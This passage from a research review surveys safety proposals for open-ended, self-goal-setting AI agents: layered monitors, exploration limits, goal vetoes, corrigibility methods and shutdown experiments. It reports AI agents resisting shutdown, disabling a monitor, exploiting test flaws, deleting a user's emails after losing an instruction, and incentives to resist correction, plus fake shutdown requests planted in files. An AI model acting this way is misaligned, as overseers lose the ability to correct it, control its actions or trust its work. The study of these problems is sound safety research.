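Hughes and colleagues suggest that automated explanations, or systems designed partly to teach their users, could help people keep up with open-ended systems well enough to oversee them. A system should also alert people to unexpected and potentially important results so that they can guide its work. Hughes and colleagues consider directing such a system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness an open problem. They also want safety measures that improve after each failure, which is sensible when failures are small but would not help if the first one were catastrophic.

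Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight to handle the volume of outputs. Monitors that use little compute check every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable monitors or to people. If a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day and the first monitor passes on 1%, people have to review only 100. However, people never see a dangerous artifact that the first monitor misses, and that monitor is most likely to miss something new. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that keep learning alongside the system and might even be open-ended themselves. They cite no working example, and people would then have to predict and supervise the overseer as well.

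Their proposal to monitor agents' written reasoning has received more practical study. *SEABench* (2026), a safety benchmark for self-evolving agents, demonstrates this approach. Its agents improve without retraining, so the monitor does not have to track changes to the underlying model.

### Limits on exploration

Sheth and colleagues also propose restricting what the system explores with a complexity budget, which would cap how complicated an artifact can be or how far it can differ from the previous one. For example, a coding agent could change at most 200 lines between reviews. This would give people time to follow the work, but small changes can have large effects, as the sudden jump in the replay experiment shows. Sheth and colleagues cite no test of such budgets.

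Constrained exploration would keep a system within a small distance, ε, of behaviours known to be safe. Reinforcement learning already has such methods, including "shields" that block unsafe actions while a robot learns to navigate. Distance is harder to define for an open-ended agent. For example, "heat the water" and "heat the oil" differ by one word, but the second is much more dangerous. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge risk where nobody can write an exact formula, though the constraint would then depend on the accuracy of those judgements.

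Some rules should hold whatever goals the agent explores, like the invariant goals described earlier. Developers already train language models to follow written principles and to reason about whether an action complies with them. But a rule helps only while the agent can access it. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenClaw, an AI agent managing a user's email. The agent had been instructed to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its software compressed its working memory, and it began deleting emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Rules that must always hold therefore need to be kept safe outside the memory that the agent manages.

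Because any of these measures could stop working as the system changes, Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation. Researchers have partly put this into practice. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes testing safety every 20 steps while agents learned from stored experience. Attacks began to succeed more often early in the process, and no model returned to its initial level of safety, even though all the stored experience came from harmless tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that models became less safe after training on data or tasks they had generated themselves. A single test before learning began would have missed these changes. Sheth and colleagues also want benchmarks to change along with the system, which is harder because someone has to think of the new dangers to include.

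### Whether speed, novelty and safety conflict

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original the artifacts are, and safety is how well the system respects constraints and avoids harm. They don't derive this trade-off. The formal conditions for open-endedness don't include speed, and they don't rule out a better monitor that makes a system safer without affecting its speed or novelty. At most, the trilemma could apply to systems where no such improvement is possible.

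Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public library of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. Security lagged behind growth, but the example includes no measure of novelty and no comparison with a similar project that grew more slowly.

A weaker trade-off between control and creativity follows if human review is the bottleneck. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week, and checking an artifact takes one hour if it is familiar and four if it is new. They can check 40 familiar artifacts or 10 new ones. If the system produces more than they can check, it has to slow down, become less original or release unchecked work. More reviewers or better tools would raise the limit, so this trade-off depends on resources and isn't inherent to open-ended systems.

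Experimental evidence also suggests a tension between safety and adaptation. In *SEABench*, self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that had not evolved. The tested cases may not represent ordinary use, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of speed and novelty.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, derive a different trilemma from stated assumptions. They argue that a society of AI agents can't keep evolving, stay isolated from human correction and remain safe. Let π* be the distribution of outputs that people would consider safe, and Θₜ the state of the agents after round *t*. If each state depends only on the previous one, a standard theorem about information gives:

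*I*(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π*; Θₜ)

Here *I* measures how much information the agents' state carries about the human standard. Without outside help, that information can't increase, but it can shrink because agents train on a limited sample of their own outputs. If a safe behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agents draw 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear. Training then does nothing to preserve it, and Wang and colleagues assume that it tends to become rarer.

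The inequality also allows the information to stay constant, so the decline depends on this extra assumption and on some safe behaviours already being rare. The argument supports a tendency toward less safety, which is weaker than the impossibility Wang and colleagues claim. They tested two isolated systems built on a small language model for 20 rounds. In the one that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Since both systems were isolated, the test can't show how much outside correction would have helped. If the argument is right, people can avoid this trilemma by giving up isolation, for example by filtering the training data or restoring an earlier version when safety declines.

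Sheth and colleagues also respond to people who are less worried about open-ended AI or doubt that anyone can control it. Some researchers think groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in longer, freer runs, and that groups can also amplify failures. Others point out that open-ended search can improve safety by generating varied attacks to test a model. Sheth and colleagues agree but note that the same creativity can produce failures that no test covers.

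A further objection is that constraints will either fail or stifle the system, and that too much caution will delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This is milder than their position in the introduction, where they say that people must address the risks before further development. Their answer addresses the concern about delay but not the possibility that constraints will fail. If no constraint worked, early analysis could show only that nobody should deploy the system.

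### Deciding which misalignment is acceptable

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible for robots capable of open-ended learning, because people disagree about values and about who should choose them, values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them fully. Even a closely aligned robot might do something unacceptable, so they argue that society should ask which remaining risks to tolerate. They compare this to building a playground, where the builder can't prevent every fall but can limit the height and soften the ground.

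They set three conditions for accepting a residual risk. The harm must have credible limits, given its severity, how easily people can reverse it, and who is exposed. Someone must be able to justify the risk publicly, because even a small risk is unfair if it falls entirely on people who had no say. The judgement must also stay open to revision, because risks can change. For instance, playground equipment that was once safe can burn children as summers get hotter.

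To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in four stages:

| Stage | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers test the robot's reliability, disclose what they don't know and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that can't see |
| Context alignment | Experts list what could go wrong in a particular place and role, then approve the use, reject it or require changes to the robot or its surroundings |
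| Normative alignment | An organisation such as a hospital introduces the robot gradually, phases out unwanted behaviour and defines an "authorized envelope" of behaviour the robot may learn |
| Individual alignment | People use the robot at home within that envelope, supported by licences, insurance and a team that can remove a faulty robot |

Many of these mechanisms resemble existing rules for products, workplaces and pets, but the authorised envelope would have to restrict what the robot learns. That raises the same technical problem as constrained exploration, and van Lier and colleagues don't explain how to solve it. Two behaviours that are each safe in a hospital might be dangerous when combined in a home.

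The framework is still a proposal. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would enforce them. They also rely on a robot's body and surroundings to limit what it can do, much as people live safely with animals whose exact behaviour they can't predict. They leave software agents with internet access, which have fewer such limits, to future work.

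## How much of its own goals an agent may set

An authorised envelope limits what a robot may learn, but people also have to decide how much of the goal-setting to leave to the robot. Van Lier and colleagues describe levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system works out how to reach a goal set by someone else. A more autonomous system also breaks an assigned task into subgoals. At the highest level, an open-ended learner is assigned only the "meta-task" of learning as much as it can. In a footnote, they set aside final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as a mark of "human or full autonomy". The scale below adds a level for final goals and another for agents that choose goals within a purpose people have stated.

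| The agent chooses | People choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions | The goal | AlphaGo picks moves in order to win at Go |
| Its actions and subgoals | The final task | A Waymo self-driving car plans a route and avoids obstacles on the way to a passenger's destination |
| Its goals within a purpose | The purpose | A simulated robot arm, told to learn to manipulate blue objects, practises with a blue cube |
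| Any goal it can learn from | The instruction to keep learning | LMA3, the agent in the text kitchen, invents its own kitchen tasks |
| Its final goals | Nothing | A kitchen robot abandons learning and takes up growing mould for its own sake (hypothetical) |

The last step is hard to define. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe call an agent autonomous if it generates its own goals, and they treat this as all or nothing. The goals come from motivations, such as curiosity, hunger or greed. Greed isn't a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead an agent to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. In their simple example, an engineer specifies the motivations, so an agent could be autonomous by their definition even though its designer chose everything its goals ultimately serve. To reach the fifth step, it would have to replace its motivations as well.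 The coding assistant that spelled its name in cubes had no assigned task, but its training presumably shaped what it chose to do, so it isn't a clear example either.

### Freedom to act and freedom to choose ends

These scales also disagree about what autonomy is. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to decide how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, having goals of one's own. A drone that plans its own route to a destination chosen by its operator has only executive autonomy. Castelfranchi (2011) called goal autonomy the true form and stressed that an agent is always autonomous from someone in particular and in a particular context.

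Much recent work measures executive autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its example for every level is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises documents. At level 5 the agent plans the work, analyses the data and writes the report, while the user can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch.

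An agent can therefore reach the top of this scale without ever choosing a final goal. Conversely, an agent that invents all its own goals but waits for a person's approval before pursuing each one would rank below level 5, despite its high goal autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to describe autonomy when it sorts agents by risk, so an organisation that looked only at these levels could miss a change in who chooses the goals.

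*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy and goal complexity separately. Its autonomy scale runs from complete dependence on a person to acting without oversight. Its goal complexity scale runs from pursuing a single simple goal, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. The goal complexity scale comes closer to measuring goal autonomy, but it combines how hard the goals are with who chooses them. LMA3 doesn't fit on this scale, because it generates its own goals but many are as simple as slicing a potato.

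They also rate efficacy, which depends on how much an agent can change and whether its surroundings are simulated or physical. An agent with limited powers scores 1 out of 5 in a simulation but 3 in the physical world. Efficacy may matter more for immediate safety than either of the other scales. For example, a robot that follows orders in a real kitchen can start a fire, but LMA3 can't, even though it can pursue any goal, because its kitchen is simulated in text.

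### The purpose framework

Users often want something between a fixed task and free exploration. Someone might want a robot that is good with fruit without listing every job in advance. Left to explore freely, the robot could waste its time on irrelevant skills, search a personal bag or enter a forbidden room. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose a framework for focusing what such a robot learns. It has three main parts:

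- A purpose is what a person wants from the robot, such as "fruits sorted into different containers".
- A desire is the robot's internal version of an objective. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called missions, from its users.
- A goal is what would satisfy the desire in one particular setting, such as apples in the basket and pears in the bag.

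Purposes and desires stay the same across settings, while goals change. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, calls both needs and missions "robot purposes" but still distinguishes between them.

A robot and a person perceive the world through different senses, so nobody can directly compare what each has in mind. Baldassarre and colleagues instead compare the states of the world that would satisfy each of them. In simplified notation, let *P*(*d*) be the set of states in setting *d* that fulfil the person's purpose, and *M*(*d*) the set that fulfils the robot's mission. The two are aligned if:

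*P*(*d*) = *M*(*d*) for every setting *d*

Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment. They accept that a partial overlap may be enough for a robot to be useful.

Suppose a kitchen contains two apples, two pears and two bowls. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to put the four fruits into the bowls. If the purpose is to give each kind of fruit its own bowl, two of these fulfil it, one with the apples on the left and the pears on the right, and the other the reverse. A robot with the correct mission aims for one of these two arrangements. In a kitchen with bananas and oranges, it would work out new goals for itself without the user having to describe them.

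Now suppose the user taught the mission by showing the robot correctly sorted bowls in the first kitchen, and the robot learned to give each colour its own bowl. In that kitchen, sorting by colour and sorting by kind produce the same two arrangements, so any test of the results would show perfect alignment. The next kitchen has one red apple, one green apple and two green pears. The purpose is to sort by kind, so the apples should share a bowl, but the robot puts the green apple with the pears. Both arrangements that fit the mission in the first kitchen also fit the purpose, but none does here, and further practice only makes the robot better at sorting by colour.

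The definition covers every setting, while a user can test only a few. A good test would use settings where likely wrong missions give different results, such as one that includes a green apple from the start. But the tester has to guess what the robot might have misunderstood.

Stating the purpose in words avoids some of this guesswork, though the robot can still misinterpret the words. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built a system in which one language model questions the user until the user accepts its description of the task. Another model turns the description into missions, and a third writes a formula for each mission, called a drive, that measures how far the robot is from completing it. For "red apple on the right side", the drive is max(0, 0.5 − *x*), where *x* is the apple's position across the table, so it falls to zero when the apple reaches the middle.

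The experiment used 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks. Conversation with the user brought the descriptions much closer to an ideal version written by hand. This took 4.5 rounds on average with text alone, and 3 when the user also supplied a picture of the intended result. But in the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, the system failed to produce valid drives in 6 of 15 cases, even though users had approved the descriptions. Ambiguous descriptions often produced different drives on repeated runs, which could serve as a warning. But a consistent misunderstanding would not trigger that warning. The tasks also all took place on a tabletop, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a mission carries over to a new setting.

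A stated purpose can also focus what a robot learns on its own. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, told a simulated robot arm to learn to manipulate either blue or green objects. A language model picked out the relevant objects, and the arm earned extra reward for approaching and lifting them. The arm learned to place the relevant cube in a box, but lost some skill with the other objects. Two methods without a stated purpose never began to learn the box task. This kind of purpose determines only which objects the robot practises with, so a robot that learned to handle glasses this way might also learn to throw them.

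### Whether safe final goals make subgoals safe

Triangular alignment compares only end states, so even a robot with the correct mission in every kitchen could do harm while carrying it out. If the purpose doesn't mention the freezer, a kitchen with sorted fruit fulfils it equally well whether or not the freezer is plugged in. The robot might unplug the freezer to charge its battery, and its mission would still match the purpose exactly.

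Acquiring resources is a particular concern because it helps with almost any final goal. Agents with very different final goals may therefore adopt the same subgoals, such as gaining money, computing power or access to more systems. This is known as instrumental convergence. Staying switched on also helps with almost any goal, which can give an agent an incentive to resist correction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the danger that an agent's actions will each seem safe but combine in harmful ways.

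The strength of this incentive depends on the final goal. A robot that has finished sorting four pieces of fruit has little use for extra resources. An agent told to learn as much as possible never finishes, because another room, tool or hour of computing always offers something more to learn. An open-ended learner may therefore have more reason to acquire resources than an agent with a narrow task, even though people gave both their final goals. Whether it acts on that reason depends on its abilities and surroundings. LMA3, for example, has nothing to acquire outside its text kitchen.

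Baldassarre and colleagues suggest adding "avoidance purposes", which give unwanted outcomes a negative value. In their example, a user asks a robot to visit a person during the day, but the robot also visits at night because nothing discourages it. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night, so a night with both scores −9. The penalty works only while the robot can't earn more than 10 by breaking the rule. A stricter option is to rank desires, so that the robot must satisfy a safety desire before any other desire can influence its behaviour. No reward could then outweigh the rule, but someone would still have to think of it. In this example, the user adds the rule only after watching the robot visit at night.

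An agent can set unsafe subgoals even when people choose its final goals, so people also have to limit how it pursues those goals and what it can access while doing so.

### The proposal to forbid full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They consider 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control. At the first four of their five levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent writes and runs new code, so it can bypass a safeguard or cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking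 other warning systems.

The false alarm is a strong argument for human checks before irreversible actions, but it has little to do with who chooses an agent's goals. The proposed ban also has little to do with who chooses them, since the sample code that Mitchell and colleagues give for their highest level still starts from a user's request. The ban could therefore apply to an agent that writes unrestricted code for an assigned task and not to LMA3, which sets its own goals but can only issue a fixed set of kitchen commands. Whether fully autonomous agents already exist also depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* says that none are in operation yet, although coding agents now routinely write and run programs.

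Mitchell and colleagues say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they also list benefits that can grow with autonomy, such as more help for users and greater efficiency. They base their conclusions on published research, product descriptions and news reports, and they don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Their work gives reasons to expect more risk from more autonomous agents, but it can't show how much the risk grows or where a ban should begin.

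Some proponents of full autonomy hope it will help researchers understand human intelligence. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support this reply, because AI solved famous problems that people had chosen.

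Feng and colleagues think the risks of their highest level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with two possible exceptions: an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world, and a task so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors. The second exception justifies supervising the work less, but it doesn't justify letting the agent choose the work's purpose, because a person can decide what a calculation is for without being able to follow it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent is contained, reliably aligned and significantly limited in its capabilities.

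In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue mainly that full autonomy is premature, because language-model agents make things up, misread ambiguous instructions and leave it unclear who is legally responsible for their mistakes. They want developers to first build systems in which people and agents work together. Progress on these problems would strengthen the case for letting agents work unsupervised more than the case for letting them set final goals, since a more reliable agent with a harmful goal would also be more likely to achieve it.

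A ban on agents that set their own final goals would also be hard to enforce. In the purpose framework, an inspector can look up a robot's needs and missions. A language model has no such list, so an inspector would have to infer its final goals from what it does. An agent that collects passwords might want them for its own ends or need them for a task someone gave it. Limits on its tools, access and irreversible actions would apply in either case.

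## Vetoing and reweighting goals, and whether an agent would resist

People can steer an agent that picks its own goals by changing how often it picks each one. Suppose the agent chooses goal *g* with probability

*P*(*g*) = *w*(*g*) × *I*(*g*) / Σ *w*(*g′*) × *I*(*g′*)

Here *I*(*g*) is the agent's interest in the goal, such as the learning-progress score described earlier, and *w*(*g*) is a weight that people set. The sum runs over every goal on the agent's list. All weights start at 1. Setting a weight to 0 vetoes the goal, and any other change reweights it.

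Suppose a kitchen agent's interest is 0.15 for slicing potatoes, 0.10 for boiling water and 0.25 for heating oil. With equal weights, it picks these goals 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. If a person halves the weight on heating oil, its share falls to a third, not a quarter, because the total shrinks too. If the person vetoes heating oil instead, the agent picks slicing potatoes 60% of the time and boiling water 40%.

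Because the weight only multiplies the agent's interest, its effect can wear off. If interest in hot oil doubles after someone halves the weight, the goal returns to its 50% share. Someone who wants a goal to keep a fixed share therefore has to keep adjusting the weights. No weight will make the agent practise a goal that doesn't interest it at all, such as opening a fridge that always opens.

### Why banning a phrase barely works

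The formula treats each goal as a single item, but an agent that states its goals in ordinary language can phrase the same goal in many ways. Suppose one kind of goal has 20 equally likely wordings, each with a probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. If the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100% after a ban, banning one wording reduces that total to about 9.5%, and banning ten reduces it to about 5.3%. A language model can also generate new wordings faster than a person can list them.

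A veto therefore has to act on meaning or on behaviour. A second model could check whether the meaning of each proposed goal puts it in the forbidden kind. If it caught 95% of forbidden goals, their share would fall from 10% to about 0.55%, or five or six attempts in 1,000 episodes. Misses might become more common in practice, because an agent like LMA3 stores every goal it reaches. A wording that the check misses once can then come up repeatedly unless the check also covers the stored list.

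A veto on behaviour blocks the act itself, however the goal is worded, for example by stopping the agent from turning on the stove while there is oil in the pan. It also applies when a forbidden goal is a step towards a permitted one. "Fry an egg" would pass a check for goals about heating oil, even though the agent has to heat oil to do it. But someone has to specify the dangerous behaviour well enough for the veto to detect it in time.

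### What an agent gains by deferring

All of this assumes that the agent leaves the weights and checks alone. LMA3 has no choice, since it can only issue kitchen commands, but an agent that can edit its own files might be able to change them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent would have a reason to interfere. In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know how good the plan is. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

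| The robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an accurate person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best, even if the person makes some mistakes, because their decision contains information the robot lacks. If they decide wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which beats switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%.

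A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it gives the plan a 95% chance of being good, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring wins only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. A robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of a mistaken stop makes deferring worse. Not deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

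An agent that sets its own goals can have this certainty built in. The robot in the game serves the person, so the person's objection is evidence that the plan is bad. An autotelic agent's goal comes with its own reward function, and a person's objection is not evidence of whether the agent would satisfy that function. If reaching the goal is worth 10 to the agent and people stop 40% of such goals, pursuing it despite objections is worth 10, while deferring is worth 6 on average.

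Designers could restore the incentive by making the agent treat its goals as guesses about what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions available, and an open-ended agent has many. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

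### Indifference and interruption

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for agents that accept correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out their criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

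Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's utility so that it expects to do equally well whether or not people stop it. If finishing a task is worth 10 and being stopped is worth 0, adding 10 to the value of being stopped removes the agent's reason to resist. However, the agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that the technique doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that any agents it creates will also accept shutdown.

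Self-set goals make the compensation harder to calculate, because each new goal needs its own amount and the value of a new goal is the hardest to estimate. If the agent expects 10 from a goal, compensation of 8 still leaves it a reason to avoid being stopped, while compensation of 12 gives it a reason to provoke a stop. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) goes further and defends building agents that want to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had objected that such agents might manipulate people into shutting them down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks.

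Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in 2016 how interruptions affect learning. For example, a robot that people often stop at the kitchen door might learn to avoid the door. Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change of policy imposed from outside. They showed that if the frequency of interruptions is limited, off-policy methods still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions. This is encouraging for autotelic agents, because hindsight relabelling already requires off-policy learning.

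The result covers how the agent learns to act but not how it chooses goals. Under the learning-progress formula given earlier, slicing potatoes had an interest of 0.15 when success rose from 20% to 50%. If people then interrupt so many attempts that success falls back to 20%, its interest rises to (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The interruptions would make the agent choose the goal more often, at least until the success rate settled. Designers can prevent this by leaving interrupted attempts out of the success record.

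### Newer proposals and their costs

Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad objects that the proof describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may do harm. This is a good reply for agents that care about what people want, but an agent that sets its own goal may not care.

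Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length, and so has no reason to extend its run. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs while collecting as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad points out a drawback. In one such world, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The trained agent still picks the short game about half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. An agent whose purpose is to keep learning could lose a lot this way.

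Hudson (2025) tries to avoid this drawback in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Suppose that to reach its target, a robot must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and that a button off to one side disables such requests. Going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, detouring to the button is worth 9, and going straight and accepting is worth 6. An ordinary robot refuses, and if its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour.

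Hudson's method lets the robot refuse a request without penalty. If the robot accepts, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus. Under this method, walking straight there and accepting earns 10 plus the bonus, while the detour earns at most 9 plus the bonus. The robot also counts only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the robot performs as well as before until a request arrives.

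In one experiment, Hudson tested a change of goal with an agent that earned reward for picking any fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Ideally, the agent would neither avoid the update nor seek it out. Hudson's method came closest to this, although large rewards for accepting updates worked almost as well.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of runs when their goal was simply to pass, and in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, so being willing to accept shutdown didn't stop the behaviour that would trigger it. The method also relies on good estimates of the reward the agent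 would have earned by refusing, and it doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates in ways that don't reduce its reward.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's aims. Deference to people comes first, followed by preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and finally the task. No reward from the task can outweigh deference. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a violation if the agent has learned each aim to within a given error. This condition is hard for an open-ended agent to meet because it keeps encountering situations unlike those it learned from.

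### When goals last only an episode

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the possibility of a veto lowers the expected value of almost any goal that takes time, provided that the agent sees no benefit in human correction. If a goal is worth 10 and people have a 20% chance of cancelling it, its expected value is 8. Cutting that chance to 5% raises the expected value to 9.5, so the agent would sacrifice up to 1.5 in value to do so. Even an agent devoted to human welfare, which has no reason to harm humanity, may have a reason to make sure that nobody uses the veto. The incentive can reverse if the agent expects people to catch its mistakes. Clark also concedes that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, which isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

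Whether an agent has an incentive to resist a veto depends on how long its goals last. In LMA3, each goal lasts for one episode, so vetoing a goal for the next episode doesn't affect the current one. A policy that learns only from rewards within an episode therefore has no incentive to protect the list of future goals. The off-switch game still applies within the episode, because stopping it early can defeat the current goal.

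No single goal outlasts its episode, but the goal generator may have longer-lasting aims. In the example at the start of this section, the average interest of the chosen goals is 0.19, and vetoing hot oil lowers it to 0.13. If designers train the generator to maximise that average over thousands of episodes, the veto removes almost a third of what it is trained to maximise, which gives the generator an incentive to resist. LMA3's generator doesn't have this incentive, because it is a language model that nobody trains on the results of its proposals. For any other agent, designers need to check which components learn from long-run results and whether those components can affect the veto.

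Selection might create such an incentive even without a training objective. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) let a series of tiny controllers steer a simulated organism. Each controller lasted longer when the organism was near food, and a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced each one that expired. No controller received a goal or a reward, yet the population became better at staying near food, in one case by constantly pushing backwards, which was not intended. The experiment had no vetoes, but if designers kept the goal generators that drew the fewest vetoes, they might select for generators whose goals are harmless or merely look harmless.

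Eric Drexler of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI is more optimistic. He contrasts agents that may defend their goals with planning models that "respond to goals as prompts". In his proposal, some models suggest plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen steps within a fixed time and budget. A person changes the goal by writing a new prompt, and the planner keeps no old goal to defend. LMA3's generator works much like this. Old goals can persist, however, if an agent writes them into notes and reads them back in the next session, as the coding assistants on the simulated island could. Drexler also accepts that agents built from language models may be opaque and may not be the best starting point for safe AI.

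### Tests of shutdown with language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad reports, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

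Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes per version, and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of episodes when it had no advance warning, in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown, and in 100% when the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Compliance stayed at 100% even when Gemini was to be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Gemini also always complied under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished the maths.

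Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In a third of the failures without a warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with 100 runs per version, found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown about 15% of the time, but never with the clarified instructions. That zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

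A commenter on the DeepMind post replied that confusion doesn't rule out a more worrying explanation, in which the models worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, as theorists had feared, and the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. The commenter added that an agent wouldn't need a lasting goal for this, since it could reach the same conclusion afresh in every session. A member of the DeepMind team answered that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also add a rule that shutdown comes first. That answer is reasonable for an assistant that takes instructions, but weaker for an agent that writes its own goals, because the rule then has to outrank goals that nobody has read.

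### A larger test, and the problem of fake requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three software collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 trials in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 3.6% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat (which records real developers' sessions) and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

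The signature matters because an agent that obeys every message saying "stop" is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without it, and in some of these they hid a fake request in a file that the agent read during its task. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a fake request, no check |
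|---|---|---|---|
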